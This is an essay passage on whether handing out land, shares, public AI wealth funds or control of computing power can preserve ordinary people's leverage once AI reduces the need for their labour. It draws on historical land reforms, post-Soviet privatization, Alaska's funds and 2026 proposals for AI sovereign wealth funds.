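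If people's leverage in war depends on human soldiers, they might try to keep it by insisting on conscription. Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia have brought conscription back since 2015, mainly because they fear Russia. But conscripts do not reliably defend democracy. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely than other democracies to suffer coups. French conscripts helped to defeat a revolt by generals against Charles de Gaulle in 1961, but Chilean conscripts took part in the coup of 1973, and Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts serve briefly and depend on professional officers, so they find it hard to organise a collective refusal of orders.

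## What became of land and shares handed out to the many

People who expect to lose leverage as workers and soldiers could use the leverage they still have to demand property. Land and shares can bring in income even when nobody needs the owner's labour, and owners can spend that income on political parties and lawyers. But when governments have handed out land and shares to millions of people, a small group has often ended up owning most of what was handed out within a few years.

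### Why small owners sell

Ownership can become concentrated again even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose every family receives an equal plot, and each year 3% of the remaining owners have to sell because of illness, debt or a bad harvest. After twenty years, 46% of families have sold. The buyers have savings, so they can wait for a bad year, when many families sell at once and prices are low. Families may also sell cheaply because they don't know what their property is worth. Most of a factory's workers, for example, haven't seen the accounts its director has seen.

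A ban on sales may protect owners only while it lasts. In 1887 the US Congress began dividing Native American reservations into family plots, which owners could not sell for 25 years. From 1906 officials could lift the restriction early for people they judged competent, and many of those owners soon lost their land to buyers, lenders or tax collectors. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. The government had sold most of the lost land as "surplus", but about 27 million acres of it had belonged to individual families.

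### Land reforms that lasted and land reforms that failed

The best-known lasting land reforms took place in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan after the Second World War. Each government bought land from landlords and sold it cheaply to the tenants who farmed it. In most of Japan, landlords who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of rented land, and absentee landlords could keep none. South Korea took nearly all rented land and capped farms at three hectares, while Taiwan let landlords keep about three hectares of rice land.

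In Guatemala, President Jacobo Árbenz began taking uncultivated land from large estates in 1952, including land belonging to the US-owned United Fruit Company. Chile took over whole estates under Presidents Eduardo Frei and Salvador Allende. The figures below are approximate, especially those for households.

| Reform | Land affected | Households affected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1946–50 | Rented share of farmland fell from 46% to 10% | More than 4 million bought land, over two-thirds of farm households | Small owners kept most farmland |
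| South Korea, from 1948 | Rented share fell from 65% to 8% | Share of farm households renting all their land fell from 49% to 7% by 1965 | Small owners kept most farmland |
| Taiwan, 1949–53 | Rented share fell from 44% to 17% | 195,000 bought land in the 1953 programme, over a quarter of farm households | Small owners kept most farmland |
| Guatemala, 1952–54 | A sixth of farmland | 100,000 families, about a sixth of the population | Nearly all lost the land within two years of a coup |
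| Chile, 1965–73 | 40% of farmland, adjusted for quality | 60,000 to 75,000 families, perhaps one rural family in six | About 30% of the land went back to former owners |

Guatemala's reform ended with a CIA-backed coup in June 1954. Árbenz had given most families only the right to use their land for life, partly so that they could not lose it to lenders. The new government therefore had few individual titles to overturn, much as President Johnson had little trouble cancelling the freedpeople's temporary titles in 1865. Full titles might not have helped the Guatemalan families much, though, because their opponents controlled the army.

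After Chile's 1973 coup, Pinochet's government returned some of the estates taken under the earlier land reform, sold or kept others, and divided about two-fifths of the land into family farms for some 40,000 people. It excluded by decree anyone who had taken part in a land occupation. The new owners had legal titles, but they had to pay for the land, and the government withdrew most of the cheap credit, machinery and advice that had come with the reform. This made the farms very hard to keep, and by the early 1980s close to half of the owners had sold theirs.

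### Why rulers give land but withhold the title

Albertus writes in *Property without Rights* that major land reforms have affected over a billion people in more than a third of the world's countries in the last century. The people who received land rarely got full property rights. Authoritarian governments carried out most of these reforms, and Albertus argues that they withheld the rights deliberately. His earlier research suggests that dictators hand out land to weaken landowners who might otherwise support a rival.

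A government that hands out land but withholds the title keeps the new farmers dependent, because they can't borrow against the land and an official can threaten to take it away. Albertus (2021) writes in a newspaper article that such governments would rather control rural people than see them thrive and become autonomous. Mexico gave about half its land to farming communities called ejidos during the twentieth century. Until 1992 their members could not legally sell or mortgage their plots, and many relied on a state bank for credit, so opposing the ruling party was risky.

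Albertus (2020), in *The Political Origins of the Property Rights Gap*, lists other explanations for missing titles, including weak states, left-wing ideology and competing government goals, before setting out his own theory. He tests these explanations against the histories of Portugal and China. *Property without Rights* (2021) argues that weak property rights contributed to China's Great Famine. ProMarket's *Property Rights Provide an Exit from Social Institutions* (2026) discusses the further possibility that farmers don't ask for titles because local custom already makes them feel secure. Custom may well protect farmers from their neighbours, but it did little to protect Guatemalans in 1954.

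Albertus finds that democracy and foreign pressure can lead governments to extend these rights. But farmers with full rights can sell or mortgage their land, so they can also lose it. A title protects them only from the government. Banning sales protects them from buyers and lenders, but may leave them more dependent on whoever enforces the ban. A public stake in AI companies would face the same difficulty.

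### How Russian managers gathered control

Between 1992 and 1994, Russia tried to make its whole population shareholders. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, describe the programme, which drew on some of their own ideas. State firms first became companies whose shares the government owned. Their workers and managers then chose between three ways of getting some of those shares. In 77.8% of firms, they chose the option that let them buy 51% of the shares, with full voting rights, at 1.7 times the assets' book value in July 1992, which inflation had made an extremely low price.

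About 150 million Russians could collect a voucher from a savings bank for 25 roubles, or about five cents, and by the end of January 1993 the banks had handed out almost 97% of them. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles. Its owner could sell it, put it into an investment fund, or exchange it for shares at an auction, where most bidders received however many shares a voucher turned out to buy. Insiders had usually taken about half the company before the auction, and the average auction covered only 22% of a company's shares.

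Control of a company cost very little. The average firm at auction had about 1,300 employees and sold 22% of its shares for about 5,300 vouchers. At roughly $10 a voucher, the price implied by Moscow trading figures, those shares cost about $53,000, which valued the whole firm at about $240,000. On a busy day, the main Moscow exchange traded 60,000 vouchers or more, enough to buy the auctioned shares of eleven such firms.

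Russian workers held large stakes at first, but managers were in a good position to buy them out. Wages often came late and prices were rising fast, which gave workers reason to sell, but a worker who sold to an outsider could lose his job. Many companies also kept their own shareholder registers, so directors could see who was selling and obstruct buyers they disliked. *Employee Ownership and Corporate Governance in Russia* (2008) describes worker-shareholders as obedient to directors, unlike those in many other post-communist countries.

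Investment funds might have represented small owners against the managers. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, by Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, surveyed 148 Russian funds with shares in about 5,000 companies and found that the funds had relatively little influence because insiders dominated the companies. Boycko and colleagues explain that the reformers had rejected a system of large state-sponsored funds, partly because managers would have fought it and politicians might have captured the funds.

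People who sold their shares early missed a large percentage gain. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, calculates that $150 million invested in a basket of leading Russian shares in November 1995 would have been worth $5.2 billion in May 2008, or 35 times as much. But at that rate, $10 worth of shares would have grown to only about $350. A voucher could not have made a family independent of its employer or government, even if the family had kept its shares and nobody had cheated it.

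### Loans for shares

The public had no part in the loans-for-shares deals of 1995, which are often confused with voucher privatization. The government needed money but parliament had banned it from selling its shares in oil companies, so it borrowed about $800 million from selected businessmen. As security, it gave them stakes in 12 large companies to manage. If it did not repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the stakes and keep 30% of any profit. It did not, and the lenders mostly sold the stakes to themselves at rigged auctions.

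Treisman agrees that the process looked corrupt but argues that its effects were smaller than commonly believed. The stakes made up 8% to 10% of the value of the Russian stock market. Relative to 1995 share prices, the three best-known "oligarchs" saved about $185 million, while Soviet-era managers of the oil companies LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz saved about $542 million. Only eight of the 87 Russians on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 2008 had anything to do with the auctions.

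Surgutneftegaz's own pension fund won the auction for the company's shares, which was held in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day. On paper the workers' savings had bought 40% of the company, but the managers controlled the fund and therefore the shares. The beneficiaries of a public AI fund could likewise lack control of its shares if the people who ran it answered to the company or the government instead of to them.

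The new owners then targeted the remaining small shareholders, sometimes, Treisman says, by issuing new shares. If small shareholders own 490 of a company's 1,000 shares and its directors sell another 1,000 cheaply to a friendly firm, the small shareholders' stake falls from 49% to 24.5% although they have sold nothing. The oligarchs' own holdings were also insecure. From 2003 the Russian state used huge tax claims to break up Yukos, one of the largest of these companies.

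### Czech funds and the stripping of companies

The Czech programme began before Czechoslovakia split up, and it gave investment funds a much larger role than Russia's did. Citizens paid about $35, roughly a week's wages, for a book of points, which they could use to bid for shares or hand to a fund. Few signed up until a young businessman, Viktor Kožený, advertised that his Harvard funds (unconnected with the university) would pay back ten times the price of the book after a year. About 8.5 million Czechoslovaks took part in the first round and entrusted 72% of their points to funds.

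The funds solved one problem of scattered ownership, because a company manager who could ignore a hundred thousand small shareholders could not so easily ignore a fund with 20% of the votes. But the people running the funds had their own reason to take assets from the companies. If a fund manager who owns 2% of a company gets it to sell a building worth 100 to his private firm for 20, he gains 80 as the buyer and loses 1.6 as a shareholder. Czechs called this "tunnelling". A small investor who noticed it would have to pay for a lawsuit that mostly benefited other shareholders.

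Regulation was weak, and some funds escaped most of it by becoming ordinary companies. Kožený's funds did this in the mid-1990s, and much of their money went abroad. He moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court convicted him of fraud in his absence in 2010. Most of the other large funds belonged to banks that the state still partly owned. These banks could be reluctant to press companies that also owed them money.

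*Investment Privatization* (2002), which relies mainly on Czech evidence, concludes that some funds had a positive influence on the companies they held, partly because banks had access to scarce capital. This finding is about company performance, and a fund could improve a factory while leaving the people who had handed over their points with little income and no say.

### The dispute over rapid privatization

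Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had hoped that profit-seeking private owners would revive Russian industry. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), they try to explain why this didn't happen. They argue that rapid mass privatization is likely to lead managers and controlling shareholders to enrich themselves at the company's expense unless a country already has institutions that can stop them. Russia made things worse by selling control of its largest companies cheaply to people who were skilled at enriching themselves this way. High taxes, corruption and organised crime also made looting a company more attractive than improving it. Fox and Heller, in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (2000), put more of the blame on how the programme divided up firms and gave shares to insiders.

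Defenders reply that waiting for good institutions would have meant leaving the companies with managers who were already stealing from them. Treisman points out that oligarchs and Soviet-era managers took assets from state-controlled companies to buy shares in others. Boycko and colleagues add that parliament would have blocked a programme less generous to insiders. Their aim was to stop politicians from using firms to hand out jobs and favours, and broad ownership was mainly a way to win support for that.

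The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010) credits privatization with Russia's growth of about 7% a year from 1999 to 2008, though rising oil prices also helped. Treisman's comparison of oil companies is more useful because they all faced the same prices. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose 62% at the companies oligarchs had bought through the loans-for-shares program, 46% at those Soviet-era managers had bought, and 15% at three state-owned ones.

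The ordinary firms did much worse. Brown, Earle and Gehlbach (2012), in *Privatization*, studied manufacturers, which included most of the roughly 16,000 companies in the mass programme. Selling a firm to Russian owners reduced its productivity by 3% to 5% on average, though results improved after 2002. Firms did better in regions with more officials, perhaps because those officials were more capable or because corrupt ones had to compete for bribes. This gives some support to Kraakman and colleagues' emphasis on institutions.

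Defenders of the Russian programme have a reasonable case on efficiency for the large oil companies and a weaker one for everything else. They can say little in its favour on broad ownership, and few claim otherwise. If handing out shares is meant to give people lasting power, the programme failed even where its companies prospered.

### Alaska's shares that nobody could sell

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 took the opposite approach to the Russian vouchers. Alaska Natives gave up their claims to most of the state in return for 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Congress put both into 12 regional corporations and about 200 village corporations. It later added a thirteenth regional corporation, without land, for Natives living outside Alaska. Each eligible person alive on 18 December 1971 generally received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received 100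 in a village corporation. The shares are separate from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays a dividend to nearly all the state's residents.

Shareholders could leave their shares to heirs but could not sell them for twenty years. As 1991 approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land, as had happened to the family plots on other reservations. Congress therefore changed the law in 1988 so that the ban would continue unless holders of a majority of a corporation's shares voted to end it. No regional corporation has ended the ban. Congress also protected undeveloped land from property taxes and most creditors, so that a badly run corporation could go bankrupt without losing that land.

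That protection mattered because many of the corporations did badly at first. The economist Steve Colt calculated that between 1973 and 1993 the regional corporations lost about $380 million, roughly 80% of their original cash, in their own business operations. Several survived largely because Congress briefly let them sell their tax losses to profitable companies. Some later became very successful, helped by oil, minerals and federal contracts. The law requires regional corporations to share 70% of their income from timber and minerals, so people in regions without oil receive some of the proceeds.

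The ban on selling shares kept the land and the votes in Native hands, but it restricted individual shareholders and did not ensure that the corporations were run well. Shareholders could not sell shares to start a business or pay a medical bill, and their dividends varied enormously between regions. Because no one could take over a corporation by buying its shares, shareholders could remove bad managers only by organising enough votes. Children born after 1971 received no shares unless they inherited them or existing shareholders voted to issue new ones, which several corporations have since done. Some corporations also cut down forests that their own shareholders used for hunting.

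### Where ownership stayed broad

People are more likely to keep what they receive if they can use it. Japanese and Korean tenants who became owners grew the same rice as before but no longer paid rent, so they benefited from the first harvest onward. Taiwan's reform allows a rough comparison between land and shares, because the government paid landlords partly in shares of four state companies. Many small landlords quickly sold their shares for less than face value, and a few wealthy families built up large holdings. The tenants mostly kept their land, partly because they were not allowed to sell it until they had finished paying for it, which usually took ten years.

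Japanese farmers each owned their land outright, but a 1952 law capped most farms at three hectares, required official approval for sales, and kept companies from buying farmland. As a result, farms stayed tiny long after machines had made larger ones more efficient, and many families farmed only at weekends.

Nearly all Japanese farmers also joined agricultural cooperatives, which lent them money, sold them fertiliser and marketed their rice, so they did not have to rely on former landlords for these services. The cooperatives delivered votes to the governing party, which kept rice prices high. Taiwan had similar farmers' associations, though an authoritarian government kept close control of them. Russian shareholders had no equivalent, and Chile's government dismantled the cooperatives that might have helped its new farmers.

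The three East Asian reforms had all these advantages at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The old landowners had also lost much of their power, an advantage other countries would struggle to copy. American troops occupied Japan. In South Korea, many landlords had cooperated with Japanese rule, and inflation during the Korean War destroyed most of the value of the bonds they had received for their land. Taiwan's rulers had come from mainland China and owed local landlords nothing. Landowners in Guatemala and Chile kept their wealth and their friends in the army, and recovered land within a few years.

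The owners of AI companies are in a much stronger position than Japan's landlords in 1946, and AI may make them stronger still. If the public won shares from them, it would have to keep those shares while the previous owners still ran the companies, as Russian workers had to keep theirs while their managers stayed in charge. The shares would be safer if they came with votes that somebody independent could cast for the public, and if the companies were banned from issuing new shares that reduced the public's stake.

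## Public funds and citizen shares in AI companies

A government could hold AI shares for the public instead of handing them out, so that nobody could buy them cheaply from people who needed cash. People would then depend on the government to pass on the income and to use the shares' votes in their interest. Owning the shares personally would avoid that dependence, but people could sell too early or have too few votes to make a difference.

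### How much control each scheme gives citizens

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank schemes for sharing the gains from AI by how much control citizens get over the capital that produces those gains, such as companies and machines. A universal basic income gives citizens very little control, because the government pays everyone cash and citizens can influence the companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them.

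A sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a state owns for its population, gives citizens somewhat more protection. The state can vote as a shareholder as well as make laws, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad to escape taxes. Universal basic capital gives more protection still, because each citizen personally owns shares or other assets, though the government may restrict sales. Devices that would let citizens switch off equipment they own rank highest.

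| Scheme | Who casts the shareholder votes | Who must act before people are paid | How people could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Private owners | The government | The government cuts the payment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government or its trustees | The company, then the government | The government redirects the income or sells the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, if the shares carry votes | The company | Citizens sell, the company issues new shares to others, or the government takes the shares |

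The ranking is only approximate. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run fund could use its votes so forcefully that citizens had more influence than they would as individual shareholders. Suppose the public owns 20% of a company. A fund can cast all of those votes together. If citizens hold the shares themselves and only one in ten of them votes, they cast 2% of the company's votes, probably not all for the same side.

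Trammell and Ho also ask why the state shouldn't give people cash and let them buy shares if they want. They answer that people might save too little, that a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, and that widespread ownership might protect everyone, including those who own nothing, from a few very rich owners.

They are not sure that control matters as much as its supporters think. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose work has little market value, so payments might continue even if few people's work had much market value. That is a fair point, but pensioners vote in large numbers. The workers who pay for them also expect to become pensioners, and a government that no longer needed workers would not have to worry about disappointing them.

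### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

Alaska created its Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in 1976 and made the first deposit in 1977, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. The amendment sends at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and some other mineral income to the fund, and allows the state to use the principal only for investments. It does not guarantee a dividend, which legislators created by ordinary law. The first payment, in 1982, was $1,000 for each resident.

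In 2016, after falling oil prices left the state with a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money legislators had approved for dividends. Each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the dividend law required the state to transfer the money automatically. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that legislators had to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and that the governor could veto it.

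The state has not followed the legal formula for calculating the dividend since 2016. Mike Dunleavy became governor in 2018 after promising to pay the full amount, but legislators kept approving less. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. Senate, lists payments of $3,284 in 2022 (including a one-off sum for energy costs), $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 payment was the same dollar amount as the first one, although prices had more than tripled in between.

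The fund kept growing. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts it at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for every Alaskan. If the state paid out 5% of that as dividends, each would get about $6,000 a year. Alaska instead spends most of what it takes from the fund on public services, so residents still benefit, and they pay no state income tax. But people relying on an AI dividend would have to fear a similar shift away from dividends. Alaska's constitution stopped politicians from spending the principal but let them decide who received the income.

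Norway's fund has less legal protection than Alaska's. It holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but it rests on an ordinary law that parliament could change by a simple majority. Governments aim to spend about 3% of its value a year over time, but this guideline is a political agreement, not a constitutional limit. The money goes into the national budget, so Trammell and Ho consider the fund closer to a scheme of free public services than to one that pays citizens dividends.

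Norwegian politicians have let the country's sovereign wealth fund grow since its first deposit in 1996. They answer to voters who use the services it pays for, and they still depend on taxpayers for most of the budget. The fund also invests only abroad and generally may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, so ministers can't use it to run Norwegian firms. A US fund with large stakes in American AI companies would lack this safeguard.

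### Sanders's bill for half of the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares for a public fund to own 50% of it. A company with 1,000 shares would issue 1,000 more, so a shareholder who had owned 10% would then own 5%. A company that combined AI with other business would have to separate the two within 90 days.

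The bill deals well with dilution, through which Russia's small shareholders lost much of their stake after privatization. If a company later sold 200 shares to investors, it would have to give the fund another 200. The fund would also receive half of every class of share, including any that give founders extra votes. With half the votes, it could block any shareholder decision that needed a majority, or pass one with the support of a single other shareholder.

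Seven commissioners would cast these votes and choose the fund's representatives on company boards. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five years and could not own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years afterwards. They would have to publish their votes every three months and promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The board representatives could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests.

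The right to payment is much weaker. The Senate bill "authorizes" Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care, but Congress would have to approve the spending. A future Congress could therefore do what Alaska's politicians did, without repealing anything.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates an initial payment of over $1,000 a person. In *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026), Sanders said company dividends would pay for this, but acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. For illustration, if companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person. The commissioners could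 press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on research and data centres.

According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. If it did, companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), which does not specify the grounds. One obvious ground is the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. Sanders describes the transfer as an excise tax, so a court would have to decide whether the government can collect half a company as a tax.

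### What AI companies and other governments have proposed

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Its proposals include a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. According to a CNBC report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*, the company could donate shares to start the fund, which would then invest in a diversified range of assets. Sam Altman first suggested this to the Trump administration in 2025.

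The *Financial Times* reported on 2 July that the stake under discussion was 5%. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). That is about $125 for each American, and paying out 5% of it each year would give each person about $6. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that Altman wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same share, but Universal Asset Owners found no indication that the others had agreed. If all the companies covered by Sanders's bill contributed 5%, the annual payout would be about $100 a person.

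OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration were very preliminary, according to a person familiar with them cited in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to the same article. The White House had published no details of any plan by July. Officials had also considered putting shares in AI companies into "Trump Accounts", personal investment accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. This would be a form of universal basic capital. The AI company Anthropic has also supported personal capital accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

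Malaysia is at an even earlier stage. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund and says he agrees in principle with Sanders's idea. His government has not said how it would finance the fund, who would receive payments or when the fund might start. Malaysia could not easily copy Sanders's bill, because the companies that supply its most advanced AI are foreign. It would have to buy their shares or tax their sales in Malaysia.

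### Claims enacted now that take effect later

A tax on AI use would suit a country in Malaysia's position. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that companies bill customers for. With a 10% tax, the government where the customer is would collect 10 cents on each $1 of tokens, wherever the model runs. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts and report them to the tax authority, although this would miss people who run models on their own machines. The proposal would also exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, so a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would not pay the tax.

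They want governments to pass the tax before AI removes their incentive to look after citizens. They base this on oil states, but exaggerate when they claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Kulveit and colleagues' objection to taxing AI profits also applies to this proposal, because the revenue would make the government less dependent on its people. The tax would protect people only if they also had some control over how the government spent the revenue.

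OpenAI's paper suggests payments that start automatically when measures of job loss pass agreed thresholds. An anonymous critique, ylhtools-web's *Policy Analysis*, points out that the paper does not specify who would choose the measures. This gap is serious because a trigger based on the unemployment rate might never start payments if people who lost their jobs stopped looking for work, while one based on the share of adults in work probably would.

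The advantage of passing such laws early is that a later government would only have to leave them in place, while opponents would need a majority to repeal them. This makes stalling much harder. But people would have to wait for the benefit, and the laws could be repealed in the meantime. In the earlier franchise example, a payment of 10 in every period was worth 100 without any risk of repeal and 69 with a 5% chance of repeal each period, a loss of 31%. If the payments start ten periods from now, they are worth 35 without that risk and 14 with it, a loss of 59%.

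Past examples suggest that deferred laws survive when nobody powerful wants to stop them. In 2010 the US Congress passed a tax on expensive employer health plans, to start in 2018. Employers and unions opposed it, and Congress postponed it twice, then repealed it in 2019 before it raised any money. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67, starting with people who turned 62 in 2000. That change went ahead, but it saved the government money. A token tax that AI companies disliked would be more like the health tax.

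Legislators can also cut automatic payments just before people need them. A 1970 law gave unemployed Americans extra weeks of benefits whenever national or state unemployment passed a set level. In 1981 Congress abolished the national trigger and raised the state thresholds. Unemployment reached 10.8% in 1982. Congress passed a temporary replacement that year, shortly before an election, so voters still had enough influence to win back part of what they had lost, but they might not in a largely automated economy.

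Shares transferred now avoid some of these problems. Their value rises if AI companies earn more, without any trigger, and a later government would have to take back property, which is usually harder than cancelling a payment that hasn't started. But if people don't own the shares personally, the government already holds them and wouldn't need to take them back.

### Giving rulers the income and the companies

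A fund like this could strengthen the rulers it is supposed to restrain. The government would receive income that didn't depend on people's work, and it would have influence over the companies whose AI might replace soldiers and officials. A president who controlled Sanders's commission would have half the votes in every leading American AI company.

Ownership would also make it harder for the government to regulate those companies impartially. Axios notes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial stake in whether it restricts one of the company's models. Norway has faced a mild version of this problem. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the ethical rules that could force its fund to sell shares, after the government warned that the rules might require the fund to sell its holdings in some of the largest American technology companies.

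The US government already owns shares in many companies. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, complains in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that the administration built this portfolio without Congress's approval. Trump announced a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, days after calling on its chief executive to resign. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the cost of the Intel shares at $8.9 billion and their recent value at roughly $41 billion. Taxpayers have gained on paper, but citizens have not received any dividends or votes.

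A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* says that a company gains a powerful salesperson when the government is a shareholder. He cites a *New York Times* account of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling other technology executives after the Intel deal. If AI companies expect such help, giving the government a 5% stake could be a cheap way to buy protection from regulators and competitors. Each person would then get $6 a year, and the government would be less willing to restrain the companies.

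Without public ownership, though, a few founders and investors would control the same companies. The government could also direct the companies through contracts and emergency laws without owning shares. Whether a fund makes matters worse therefore depends on who controls its shareholder votes and income.

Independent trustees could keep the votes away from the president. Sanders's bill allows the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued, so this clause may be weaker than it looks. If one party held the White House and both houses of Congress, its leaders would also write all the lists of candidates. The limit of four commissioners from one party would not stop them from choosing three sympathetic independents. Congress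 would control the spending, so a president who had captured the commission could not freely use its income, but Congress could also withhold that income from the public.

Personal ownership means citizens don't need trustees to pass on the money, but it does not always stop a determined government from taking it. In 2008 Argentina's government took over the personal pension accounts of more than nine million people, worth roughly $25 billion, and promised them state pensions instead. The accounts held minority stakes in dozens of companies. Less than three years later, in 2011, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner lifted a 5% cap on the state's votes in each company, and officials began appointing more directors to the companies' boards.

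Hungary's government pressured account holders instead of seizing their accounts. From late 2010 it told about three million people that they would lose future state pension rights if they kept their private accounts, and nearly all gave them up. Both governments still needed their people's votes, taxes and work, and both leaders won re-election. People may tolerate losing an investment they rarely see and somebody else manages, especially if the government offers something in return. An AI account might be easier to defend if it paid a regular dividend, because its owner would notice when the money stopped.

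Separating the shares' income from their votes could reduce the danger. Citizens could personally own the right to dividends, while trustees chosen by several independent bodies cast the votes. Trammell and Ho also mention shares that would let minority owners veto certain changes in company policy. If the public's shares carried a veto over, for example, selling AI systems to the domestic police, they could restrain a company without giving the government the power to run it. Courts would still have to uphold the veto against a government that wanted those systems.

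## Spreading physical control of computing power

If people could physically stop the machines that run AI, they would depend less on courts to restrain a government. AI runs on compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and somebody has to house, guard and switch on every chip.

### Four kinds of control

Control over compute can mean legal title, which lets an owner sell a chip or ask a court to return it. It can mean physical possession, which lets whoever runs the building lock the door or unplug the chip. It can mean the technical ability to authorise or stop use, which belongs to whoever holds the passwords and digital keys the chip needs to run. It can also mean control over the supply of electricity and new chips.

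Different people often own and use the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a large data centre in Memphis, and Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that some data centres have several owners, and that a company may have pledged its chips to lenders. People can also possess chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's compute.

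In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, so one supplier's refusal may achieve little if a competitor will take the work.

Legal title to chips is a weaker check on rulers than control of the building, the keys or the electricity. If citizens owned 30% of the chips in a company's data centre and the company ignored their instructions, they would have to sue, and the chips would keep running in the meantime. If citizens had the chips in their own building, a ruler would have to send someone to take them. If they also held the keys, the ruler could not use the chips just by taking them. Anyone who controls the building, the keys or the electricity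 can stop a chip, but using it takes all three. People could therefore win a veto over rulers' compute more easily than they could win independent compute.

### Who holds AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rented abroad.

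The best-known AI companies mostly rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, so the companies that own the data centres could cut them off as well as ordinary users. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when manufacturers had sold about 20 million.

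According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many of the machines remotely, so location doesn't determine who uses them. In a set of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI compiled, companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell.

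The largest AI data center by power capacity is New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The next largest are Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin by 2028. About one in five of these estimates is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

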